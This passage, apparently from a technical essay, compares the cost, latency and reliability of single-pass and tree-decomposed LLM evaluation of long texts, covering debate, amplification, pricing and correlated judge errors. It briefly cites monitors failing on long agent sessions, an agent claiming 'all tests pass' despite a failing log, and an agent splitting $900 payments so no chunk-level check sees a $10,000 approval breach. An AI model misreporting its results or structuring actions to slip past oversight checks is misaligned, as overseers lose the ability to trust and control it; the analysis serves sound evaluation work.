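*Distillation* avoids the cost of running a large tree for every evaluation by training a model to give the tree's answer directly. If 10,000 books go through the 224-call tree at $2.44 each, the training examples cost $24,400. Each later single-pass evaluation saves $1.47, so the savings cover the cost of the examples after about 16,600 books, excluding the cost of the training run. Compared with the seven-call tree, a single pass saves only about 14 cents per book, so it takes many more books to recover the cost of the examples.

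Distillation saves far more on question trees. In iterated amplification, nobody has to run the full tree, because each new model learns from a single level of subquestions answered by the previous model. Each round adds one level to the tree that the model approximates. With five subquestions, one training example takes about six calls, so one example from each of four rounds takes about 24 calls, compared with 781 for one full tree of depth four. This total grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially, but each round needs many examples and its own training run. The approximation is only as good as the training, and errors from one round can carry over into the next.

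Debate also avoids the full tree, by following only one path from the root to a leaf. Wu and colleagues list debate with iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as a proposal for reducing a task to parts that people can supervise. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei have two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Each model attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement, so the argument narrows step by step to something the judge can check.

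A debate four levels deep, with one statement from each side per level, takes nine calls, eight for the statements and one for the verdict. If both debaters read the 200,000-token report from Fable 5.2's cache, input for the eight statements costs about $2.30, plus a little for rereading the exchange. The judge may need to read only the exchange and the passage it ended on.

A debate leaves some branches unexamined, so the debaters have to find the errors in them. If a summary is wrong about page 240, the judge will find out only if one debater knows this and steers the argument there. A tree with a leaf for every page would at least assign someone to page 240. Keeping the number of calls per debate low therefore depends on strong models and on training that makes them look for each other's mistakes.

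### Long-context prices in late 2026

For several important models, the provider charges more per token when a request exceeds a certain length. The higher prices apply to the entire request, including the tokens below the threshold. The calculations so far use the same price per token for long and short requests.

As of October 2025, Anthropic also charged higher rates for the whole request once its input passed 200,000 tokens. In March 2026, it removed the premium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and its later models have kept the flat price up to a million tokens, except for Claude Haiku 5.5. That model, the cheapest, costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones. Tokens read from the cache count toward the 100,000-token limit.

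OpenAI doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra's input and cached input above 272,000 input tokens and charges one and a half times as much for output. TrustList reports the same terms for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that, and Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) still lists the surcharge. Meta introduced Muse Ember on November 9 at $0.10 per million input tokens. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reports that all of the model's rates triple above 200,000 tokens.

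Neither flat prices nor surcharges closely track the computation that dense attention requires. For a dense model of GPT-3's shape, a token in a 900,000-token request would take almost seven times as many operations as one in a 9,000-token request, but Anthropic charges the same for both. Developers see only the price when choosing a method, but the companies may be using forms of attention that need less computation, or using revenue from short requests to cover the cost of long ones.

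The next table shows the effect of a threshold, using the example of a 400,000-token text such as a long agent record. The single pass reads the whole text and writes 500 tokens. Decomposition splits the text into eight chunks of 50,000 tokens, writes a 500-token note on each, and merges the notes in one final call.

| Model | Higher prices above | Single pass | Nine-call tree | Source of prices |
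| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no threshold | $3.22 | $3.41 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 272,000 | $6.43 | $3.41 | OpenAI, TrustList |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200,000 | $1.61 | $0.86 | Google |
| Muse Ember | 200,000 | $0.12 | $0.04 | EconoTimes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.04 | Anthropic |

The single pass is 6% cheaper than the tree on Fable 5.2. On every other model the tree is cheaper, and the single pass costs almost twice as much on the models that double their input price and almost five times as much on Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same basic prices, so the cheaper method differs between them only because of the threshold.

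If a surcharge makes long requests cost *m* times as much per input token, then by the earlier formula the tree is cheaper than a single pass when 6/(*c* − 1) is less than *m* − 1. Notes have to be less than a seventh as long as their input if the price doubles, and less than a quarter if it triples. The 2021 tree, which costs 2.5 times as much as a single pass at the normal price, would cost more than a single pass at double the price but less than one at triple.

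Near Muse Ember's threshold, a small difference in length can change the cost substantially. The 300-page report has 200,000 tokens, and the 700-token summary pushes the request over the threshold, so a single pass costs about 6 cents. With a couple of pages removed, it would cost about 2 cents. Two calls on half the report each, plus a third to merge their notes, also cost about 2 cents. Over 100,000 evaluations, the number of labels in the book experiment, the difference comes to about $4,000.

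Batch processing doesn't change the comparison much. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for requests that can wait, whether they are leaf calls or single passes, although a tree needs a separate batch for each level.

These prices won't last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price for the model that is a fifth below that of Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. Woolf cites data from the hosting company Vercel showing that the average price of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level by October 2026. Falling prices lower both bills, but the ratio between the bills changes only if companies also change their thresholds, discounts for cached text or the relative price of output. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for instance, launched in April with output at only twice the price of input. At that relative price, the 224-call tree costs about 1.8 times as much as the single pass,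 instead of 2.5 times.

A tree can also use different models at different levels. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2 for short prompts. With Haiku at the 200 leaves and Fable at the 24 higher nodes, the 2021 tree costs 48 cents, about half the price of a single pass with Fable. The seven-call tree, with Haiku at its six leaves and Fable at the root, costs about 6 cents, a seventeenth of the price of the single pass. The tree costs more than a single pass only when its leaves need as strong a model as its root. Evaluation may require this, because if a small model misses a false claim at a leaf, the strong model at the root has no evidence of the error.

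## Waiting time: parallel leaves and sequential levels

Every call in a tree adds to the cost, but calls that don't use each other's output can run at the same time. The minimum wait therefore depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of calls that must run one after another.

Suppose each of the 224 calls in the book experiment's tree takes 2 seconds. If the calls run one at a time, the root finishes after 448 seconds. If all the calls at each level run at once, the four levels take 8 seconds. Both schedules use 448 seconds of model time and cost the same.

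Real calls differ in length, and the root can't start until the slowest branch below it has finished. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applies this idea to a model that can start a group of helpers, called *subagents*, wait for all of them and then continue. It measures the length of a run in *critical steps*:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (steps by the main agent + steps by the slowest subagent)

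Extra subagents reduce this number only if they shorten the slowest one's work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains teams of research agents, divides total work by the length of the critical path to get an idealized speedup. For the 224-call tree, the speedup is 448/8, or 56. The ratio ignores uneven delays, communication and competition for hardware. Redundant subagents can raise the ratio because they add to the total work without saving time.

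### Passing context sideways

The tree that OpenAI built would have taken 406 seconds to run, not 8. Wu and colleagues gave each call the earlier summaries from its own level, so the last leaf had to wait for the 199 before it. Running the leaves in sequence takes 400 seconds, and the three calls above the last leaf take another 6. Calls at higher levels also wait for earlier calls at their own level, but this adds no time because they can keep pace with the leaves. The total is only 9% less than the time needed to run every call in sequence.

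The context did help. In an early test, it improved the model's predictions of what human labelers had written. But there are ways to supply context without a chain of 200 calls:

| Arrangement | Calls | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every call waits for the last | 224 | 448 |
| Each leaf needs the summary from the leaf before it | 224 | 406 |
| The same, but only within each group of ten leaves | 224 | 26 |
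| All leaves run without context, then again with the first round's summaries | 424 | 10 |
| All leaves run at once, with or without the preceding pages | 224 | 8 |

The last row is possible because the preceding pages exist before any call runs. The book experiment's 2,048-token window had too little room for them. Windows can now hold many preceding pages, but the extra input adds cost and processing time.

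Leaves that evaluate a summary may need less context from neighboring leaves than leaves that write one. Each has the complete summary in its input, which identifies the characters and gives a rough account of what has happened. But the leaf is supposed to check that summary, and if it relies on the summary for context, it may miss the summary's mistakes.

The waiting time for a tree of questions depends on whether later subquestions build on earlier answers. In the tree with five subquestions per question and 781 questions in total, if all five subquestions are asked at once, the critical path has four calls that split questions on the way down and five that answer them on the way up. At 2 seconds per call, this takes 18 seconds. If each subquestion instead depends on the previous answer, all 2,342 calls run in sequence and take 78 minutes. A four-level debate in which the debaters take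 turns also takes 18 seconds, because its nine calls must run in sequence.

### Reading half a million tokens in one call

A single pass has only one call on its critical path, but that call can be slow. Wang and colleagues timed prefill on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using one Nvidia H200 graphics processor and one request at a time. With dense attention, the model took 1.46 seconds to process 32,768 tokens and 257 seconds to process 524,288, which is 176 times as long for 16 times as much text. Their sparse attention reduced the time for the longer text to 80 seconds. At a million tokens, dense attention took 908 seconds and sparse attention took 199. At two million, dense attention took over an hour.

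Sixteen separate prefills of 32,768 tokens cover the same 524,288 tokens in about 23 seconds, even if they run one after another on the same processor. These timings exclude writing the output and combining the parts. The next table gives estimates for both, based on the time per output token that Wang and colleagues also measured. It assumes that every call writes 500 tokens and that a final call merges the 16 notes.

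| Method | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass, dense attention | 257 | 12 | 269 |
| Single pass, sparse attention | 80 | 3 | 83 |
| 17-call tree, one call at a time | 24 | 45 | 69 |
| 17-call tree, leaves on 16 processors | 2 | 5 | 7 |

On one processor, the tree is barely faster than sparse attention once writing time is included. With 16 processors it is about twelve times faster, but that comparison isn't fair, because several processors can also share a single long prefill. If 16 processors shared it perfectly, the dense prefill would take 16 seconds and the sparse prefill 5 seconds, while the leaves would still take about 1.5 seconds.

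Long reasoning reduces the tree's advantage because a model writes its tokens one after another, and the tree's critical path includes two rounds of writing, one at a leaf and one at the root, while the single pass has one. If every call writes 10,000 tokens, the tree takes about 108 seconds on 16 processors and the sparse single pass takes 141 seconds on one.

The model's small size also favors the tree, because attention makes up a larger share of the work in a small model than in a large one. On Qwen3-4B, the dense single prefill takes 11 times as long as the 16 short ones. For a model of GPT-3's shape, the operation counts used earlier give a ratio of 3.7. Commercial services can be much faster than any of these timings. Subquadratic's figure, for example, is about 10 seconds for a million tokens.

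### Slow calls, limits and batches

A tree with many leaves is very likely to include a slow call. If 1% of calls take 20 seconds instead of 2, a single pass will be slow in about one of every hundred evaluations. With 200 leaves, the chance of at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, so most evaluations would take about 26 seconds instead of 8. With six leaves, the chance is 6%. An evaluator can reduce the delay by sending a second copy of any late call, which adds a few extra calls.

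Starting and collecting the calls also takes time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, puts this overhead at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for each group of parallel agents. The 224-call tree has three levels with parallel calls, so this overhead would add 1.5 to 4.5 seconds to its 8 seconds.

*EffGen* also caps the number of agents that run at once. With a cap of 20 calls, the 200 leaves need ten rounds, and the tree takes 26 seconds. A provider's rate limit can add more delay. At 50 calls a minute, the tree's 224 calls take about four minutes, however they are arranged. A limit on tokens instead of calls would affect the tree and the single pass more evenly.

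Processing several calls together, or *batching*, makes better use of a processor. To write one token, the processor must read the model's parameters and the stored form of the text so far. With 16 leaves in a batch, it reads the parameters once for all 16. The leaves' stored text adds up to 524,288 tokens, the same as in the single pass, so writing one token for every leaf should take about as long as writing one token in the single pass, roughly 23 milliseconds. The leaves would then finish their notes in about 12 seconds instead of 42, which would reduce the tree's total on one processor from 69 seconds to about 38.

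Providers' half-price batch services lengthen the wait, especially for recursive decomposition, which needs a separate batch for each level. If each batch took an hour, the 224-call tree would take four hours to run its four levels, while the single pass would take one hour.

### Parallel agents in practice

Measurements of parallel agents show how much of the theoretical saving is achieved in practice, although these agents search the web or write code and don't evaluate anything. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, Kimi K2.5's parallel agents reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest saving at the most demanding target. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports the same range for the newer K2.6, even though it can direct far more subagents, up to 300.

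Running more agents at once doesn't guarantee a shorter wait. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Gao, Jin and colleagues compared ten models as managers of subagents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the manager avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

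Running in parallel saves coding agents less time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol building entire programs alone and with subagents. On the NL2Repo benchmark, subagents cut the average run from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes but raised the cost from $3.02 to $11.56. On the other benchmark, ProgramBench, the time went from 39.3 to 40.2 minutes and the cost from $5.69 to $18.32.

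Parallel work also helped sooner on NL2Repo than on ProgramBench. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass immediately. After five minutes, the runs with subagents passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for the single agent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, which can't pass any tests until one file connects the modules. The main agent wrote that file later when it had subagents to manage. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim, in an account of its multi-agent research system, that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does.

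Some agents don't use the parallelism available to them. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), 24.3% of 354 runs with OpenAI's Codex created subagents that never overlapped with each other, compared with 1.7% for Claude Code. A single subagent working alongside the main agent also counts as no overlap. Splitting a text into a tree with a fixed program avoids this problem because all the leaves are known at the start. Checking 30 chunks of a report is also more like gathering facts from many web pages than like writing a program, at least until the notes have to be merged.

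### Training that waits for its scores

In reinforcement learning, each update to the model needs the evaluator's scores, so a slow evaluation can hold up many processors. *DORA* (2026) describes synchronous training, in which a step can't begin until all the outputs of the previous step are complete. Many systems also use GRPO, which compares each score with the average for other outputs on the same prompt, so one late score delays the whole group.

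*StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in training for video models, where the evaluator is a large model that examines many frames and reasons at length. Giving the evaluator its own processors, so it could score each video as soon as it was ready, made training 20% to 29% slower. The processors that trained the video model still sat idle for 13% of each step, waiting for the last score. The evaluator's processors sat idle for 64% of each step, after they finished scoring.

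An output's effect on the model is its relative score multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the score's sign. As part of the solution, the system computes this quantity for both signs while the evaluator is still working, then multiplies by the score later. With two further changes, which removed duplicate computation and spread the work more evenly, training ran up to 1.41 times as fast as when each stage waited for the previous one. Some training work can therefore continue during a slow evaluation, even if the final update has to wait for the score.

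Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained language models using a model's judgments of their responses. The judging model assessed each response separately on every criterion in a list and also gave it an overall score. These judgments don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once, but the final score can't be computed until the slowest one finishes. Each model was trained for roughly 800 steps, so every extra minute of waiting per step would add about 13 hours to its training.

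Asynchronous training reduces waiting by learning from outputs from slightly older versions of the model. *DORA* limits how many versions old these outputs can be. According to *ReFlow* (2026), a low limit can't hide the delay from the slowest outputs, while a high one makes training unstable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that finished outputs also keep aging until training uses them. A slow evaluator prolongs that period. If a training step took five minutes, for example, the model would move on by at least one version during a 406-second evaluation, but an 8-second evaluation would hardly matter.

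However, training involves many evaluations at once, and a short critical path helps less when the hardware is already fully used. Suppose 1,000 books need evaluating with the 224-call tree and the hardware can run 1,000 calls at a time. The calls take 448,000 seconds in total, so the batch takes at least 448 seconds even if every tree runs its leaves in parallel. Passing context from leaf to leaf, which requires running each tree's leaves in a chain, would add almost no time because the 1,000 chains can run side by side.

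For a large batch of evaluations, the time each one occupies a processor matters more than its critical path. For 524,288 tokens on one H200, the estimates above are about 38 seconds for the batched 17-call tree, 83 seconds for a single pass with sparse attention, and 269 seconds for a single pass with dense attention.

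## How errors spread in a tree and in a long context

If each call in the book experiment's 224-call tree has a 1% chance of error, independent of the others, the chance that all 224 are correct is 0.99²²⁴, or 10.5%, and an average run contains about two errors. But any one passage reaches the root through only four calls, its leaf and the three above it. The chance that all four are correct is 0.99⁴, or 96%.

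The tree's error rate depends on the kind of error. If a summary contains one false claim that a single passage disproves, the tree misses it only when one of those four calls fails, about 4% of the time. But any call in the tree can raise a false alarm. If the summary has no mistakes and each call has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one, only about one run in ten is free of false alarms, unless calls further up reject them. A single pass with the same 1% error rate would do better on both counts, but it has to read 120,000 tokens at once, so there is little reason to expect the same rate. The tree is better at catching false claims if the single pass misses more than 4% of them.

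In theory, taking the majority answer of three calls at each node reduces a node's error rate to 0.03%, since at least two calls must be wrong. All 224 nodes are then right in 93.5% of runs, at three times the cost. A single pass can also use voting, and more cheaply. With the book in Claude Fable 5.2's cache, three passes cost about $1.29, and one costs $0.98. Caching helps the tree less because output makes up half of its cost.

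### A million steps without a mistake

Voting works very well when errors are close to random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. At roughly one error per thousand moves, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves.

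For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one of them led by *k* votes. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly. The vote lead it needs, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so extra reliability takes few additional calls. In the 224-call tree with 1% errors, requiring a lead of two votes would get every node right in 97.7% of runs, using an average of 2.04 calls per node. That is more reliable than always taking the majority of three calls, and it uses fewer calls.

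The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt already contained the strategy, so no call had to work one out, and every position had exactly one correct next move, so a program could compare the answers. Notes on a long story are harder to compare, because two leaves that describe the same plot hole will rarely use the same words. To vote on their notes, an evaluator has to restrict the leaves to short answers or have another model decide whether two notes agree.

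Even here, some errors were not random, and one move needed 18 votes. The error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle is also a chain of steps, not a tree, and it tests execution rather than judgment. In a preliminary experiment closer to recursive decomposition, Meyerson and colleagues had models split multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on each split and each result. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

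### Voters with the same blind spot

The 93.5% figure holds only if three calls on the same passage fail independently, but copies of one model tend to make errors on the same passages. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from passages that every copy misreads. Voting removes nearly all the other errors but none of these, so the chance that every node is right drops to 32%.

Using different models as judges reduces errors less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models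 were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

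The 22-point shortfall probably overstates the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some of the shared "errors" on those pairs may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 when the models were tested on choosing the better of two responses, a task closer to an evaluator's.

Other studies also find that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlation among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve. Using a different type of judge may not help. In *Decision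 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. Mixing models does help somewhat. Among the panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), those that combined frontier and open-weight models had the most accurate majority votes.

Shared blind spots also make errors at different nodes of a tree correlated. If the same model runs the leaves and the merges, it may miss a leaf's mistake again at the merge. And if the model reads sarcasm literally, it will misread every sarcastic passage. Errors then cluster, which makes both perfect runs and very bad runs more common, with perfect runs exceeding 10.5%. A single pass by that model would misread the sarcasm as well.

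### Task loss, aggregation loss and model loss

Voting deals with errors inside a call. A tree can also fail when every call does its job, because the split itself has thrown something away. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these sources of error. They express the final score as a fraction of the ideal score, and write that fraction as a product of three ratios:

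- The *task* ratio compares the best score anyone could get from perfect notes with the ideal score. It falls below one when the answer depends on links between chunks that the notes can't hold.
- The *aggregation* ratio compares the actual merging call with the best possible one, giving both of them perfect notes.
- The *model* ratio compares the score from the actual notes with the score from perfect ones.

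Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum:

system loss = task loss + aggregation loss + model loss

For example, with ratios of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score, and the losses of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.22 add up to 0.38. The losses add up to the total by definition, since the intermediate scores cancel out. Nobody can observe perfect notes, so Xu and colleagues had to infer which loss was largest by varying the chunk size.

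Their Proposition 3.1 gives conditions under which a tree of weaker calls beats a single pass by a stronger model. It assumes that the strong model's loss divided by the input length *T* increases without limit as *T* grows. It also assumes that the tree uses chunks of a fixed size and that its loss per chunk, including the overhead of combining the notes, stays below some constant. The tree's loss then grows at most in proportion to *T*, so beyond some length *T*₀ it is always smaller than the strong model's.

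The proof is sound, but the proposition is weaker than it seems. It doesn't give a value for *T*₀, and when loss grows in proportion to length, the score shrinks exponentially, so both methods could be useless by the time the tree does better. For a yes-or-no verdict, the first assumption can't hold indefinitely, because a guess is right half the time and a judge that is no worse than guessing never has a loss above ln 2, about 0.69.

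Xu and colleagues tested six tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, using chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares a single pass with the best chunk size for two of their models.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the value for a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number in a list | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
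| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The scores are accuracies, except for the open questions (F1) and the summaries (ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary). On the list of numbers, both of these models, when working in chunks, also beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in a single pass.

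Xu and colleagues sort the tasks into three regimes. Key lookup is in the trivial regime, where all the losses are small. The number, question and summary tasks are in the "brain fog" regime, where model loss dominates and splitting the input helps. Naming the speaker is in the "silo effect" regime, where task loss dominates because the clues are spread throughout the script. On that task, Llama's accuracy rose steadily from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, just below its single-pass accuracy.

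Llama got 85% of the lookup task wrong in a single pass, so the label "trivial" fits that task only when the input is split. The table overstates the benefit of splitting because it uses the best of up to seven chunk sizes. With 1,000-token chunks, Llama scored 0.15 on the multiple-choice questions, below its single-pass score. However, choosing a good size in advance may not be hard. On the open questions and the summaries, trying each size on five documents was enough to find one that scored within 0.04 of the best.

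The number task also shows how to reduce aggregation loss. If each leaf returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the root can't reliably find the second smallest overall, because the two smallest may be in different chunks. Each leaf has to return its two smallest numbers. Xu and colleagues had a model called the *planner* write such instructions, which gave better results than passing the original question to every leaf.

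All six tasks involve producing an answer. The lookup task most resembles checking a claim whose evidence is in one place, and the hidden speaker task most resembles judging something that depends on many small clues.

### Does accuracy still collapse with length?

The evidence for the proposition's first assumption comes from 2024 models and is uneven. When the list of numbers grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss more than doubled for GPT-4o mini (from 0.99 to 2.21) and Llama (from 0.94 to 2.41), but less than doubled for GPT-4o (from 0.62 to 1.11). If GPT-4o's loss on short lists is subtracted from both of its figures, the remainder more than tripled. Whether the loss more than doubled for the strongest model therefore depends on whether its short-list loss is subtracted. Even then, a single doubling of the list length is weak evidence for growth without limit.

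Newer models decline more slowly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost a roughly constant number of points each time the length doubled. From there to a million tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only another 5 to 15 points. A fall from 75 to 60 points, for example, multiplies the loss by 1.8 while the length grows eightfold, which is well below linear growth.

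Other models' scores dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. But the benchmark cuts out the middle of any input that exceeds a model's context window, so some of these drops show only that the text didn't fit.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of length alone more directly, by padding a puzzle-solving prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 with other, unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superlinear collapse now looks like a problem of weaker models, or of models near the end of their context windows, rather than a general law.

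A slower decline in accuracy can still ruin an evaluation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and that most models made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. Short tests can also miss differences between models. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short agent sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

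Part of the explanation lies in how attention works. Each token in the input has a score *s* for its relevance, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

*e*^(*s* of the evidence) / sum of *e*^*s* over all tokens

If the evidence has an attention score before softmax that is 12 points higher than that of every irrelevant token, it gets 84% of the attention among 32,000 irrelevant tokens and 14% among a million. Three near copies that score as high as the evidence reduce its share to 25% or less, even in a short text.

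In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about other nouns and sometimes about the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Almost all of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

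In those cases, the text contains two or more incompatible codes and nothing to show which is right, so reading failures don't account for all of the loss. Liu's models also had at most three billion parameters in this experiment. Still, long agent records do contain this kind of conflict. An agent may write "all tests pass" twelve times, while one log in the middle shows a failure. In a single pass, the model has to weigh the log against all twelve statements, whereas a leaf that covers only that part of the record may contain one or none of them.

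### How many findings reach the root

In a tree, each leaf call is less exposed to distracting text, but every merge can drop what a leaf found. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this loss by assuming that a call that receives *b* findings keeps each one with probability *C* × *b*^(−δ). The constant *C* is the chance that a finding survives a summary when it is the only one, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the number of findings grows.

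With *N* findings in the original material and *k* levels of summaries, each finding has to survive *k* times. In an evenly branching tree, *b*^*k* = *N*, so the chance of surviving every level is *C*^*k* × *N*^(−δ). Multiplying by *N* gives the expected number that reach the final answer, called the *yield*:

yield = *C*^*k* × *N*^(1−δ)

The formula no longer depends on the fan-out. Smaller inputs reduce the crowding at each call, but the finding then has to pass through more calls, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra level only multiplies the yield by another factor of *C*, which can't exceed one, so splitting never increases the yield in this model.

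To estimate the constants, He used 600 records of AI research agents. In 550 cases where a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned that result 57.1% of the time, which gave *C* directly. For δ, He tracked 98,768 web addresses and measured how the chance that the agent ever opened one fell as more accumulated, which gave 0.34.

Greater depth also has a benefit, because it reduces the number of items that reach the root. The root's context lasts for the whole task, so a wrong item in it stays there. An evenly branching tree passes only *N*^(1/*k*) items to its root, so if a fraction ε of items are wrong, the chance that the root receives no wrong item is (1 − ε)^(*N*^(1/*k*)). The table applies He's constants to 1,000 findings with ε at 1%.

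| Levels of summaries | Findings in the final answer | Items the root receives | Chance that none is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, as in a single pass | 55 | 1,000 | less than 0.01% |
| 2, as in the seven-call tree | 31 | 32 | 73% |
| 4, as in the 224-call tree | 10 | 6 | 94.5% |

When He multiplies the yield by this chance, the best depth at the measured values is two or three levels.

The protection is probably weaker than the last column suggests. In the model, a summary is as likely to be wrong as a single original item, but an error in a summary can pass to higher levels of the tree, as the mistaken marriage proposal did in the book experiment. The formula also treats one wrong item as a complete failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

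The loss of findings may be overstated as well. A research agent that ignores a search result may have no use for it, and He counts that as a loss. A leaf told to report every fault should keep more. If *C* were 0.95, four levels would still deliver 86% as many findings as one. If a merging call can carry up to, say, eight faults without dropping any, a tree with a fan-out of eight loses nothing at those merges. That seems plausible for evaluation, since most leaves will have no fault to report.

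Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from He because they make a different assumption about the single pass. In He's model, the log-loss of a single pass grows with the logarithm of *N*, while Xu and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 requires it to grow faster than *N*. The *ATLAS* results for the better models are much closer to He's assumption.

An agent that gathers findings one at a time rereads its growing context at every step. In 6,567 sessions of coding agents, He found that total input grew as the number of steps to the power 1.39. Splitting the work in a two-level tree keeps each context short, so the same money pays for more findings. But the second level also loses 46% of them because, in addition to *C*, a helper has about a one-in-sixteen chance of misunderstanding its instructions. A single agent delivers more for the money below 403 findings, and a two-level system delivers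 more above that. At 403, the two-level system can gather about 1,040 findings for what the single agent spends, and about 30 reach the final answer in both cases.

This crossover depends on several simplifications. The constants come from agents that search the web or write code, and He assumes that *C*, which comes from one kind of step, applies at every level of a tree. In the model, each finding also survives independently of the others, although a real summary often drops a whole topic. He leaves out the price of output tokens and the waiting time. Including output prices would probably raise the threshold, since the two-level system writes more, while including waiting time would favor the parallel helpers.

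For an evaluator, it matters more whether the material is fixed. The threshold of 403 doesn't apply to judging a finished text, because the judge can't use the savings to gather more findings, and a single pass reads the text once instead of rereading it at every step. The threshold could apply to an evaluator that works as an agent, opening files and running tests until its budget runs out.

### Faults that are spread out and faults that are buried

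The two methods tend to miss different faults. Suppose an agent needs approval to spend more than $10,000 in total, and its record shows 30 payments of $900, one in each chunk. Every leaf can correctly report that no payment in its chunk broke the rule, so the root receives no evidence of a violation. Neither voting nor a better model at the leaves would help, because no call has made an error. All of the loss is what Xu and colleagues call task loss.

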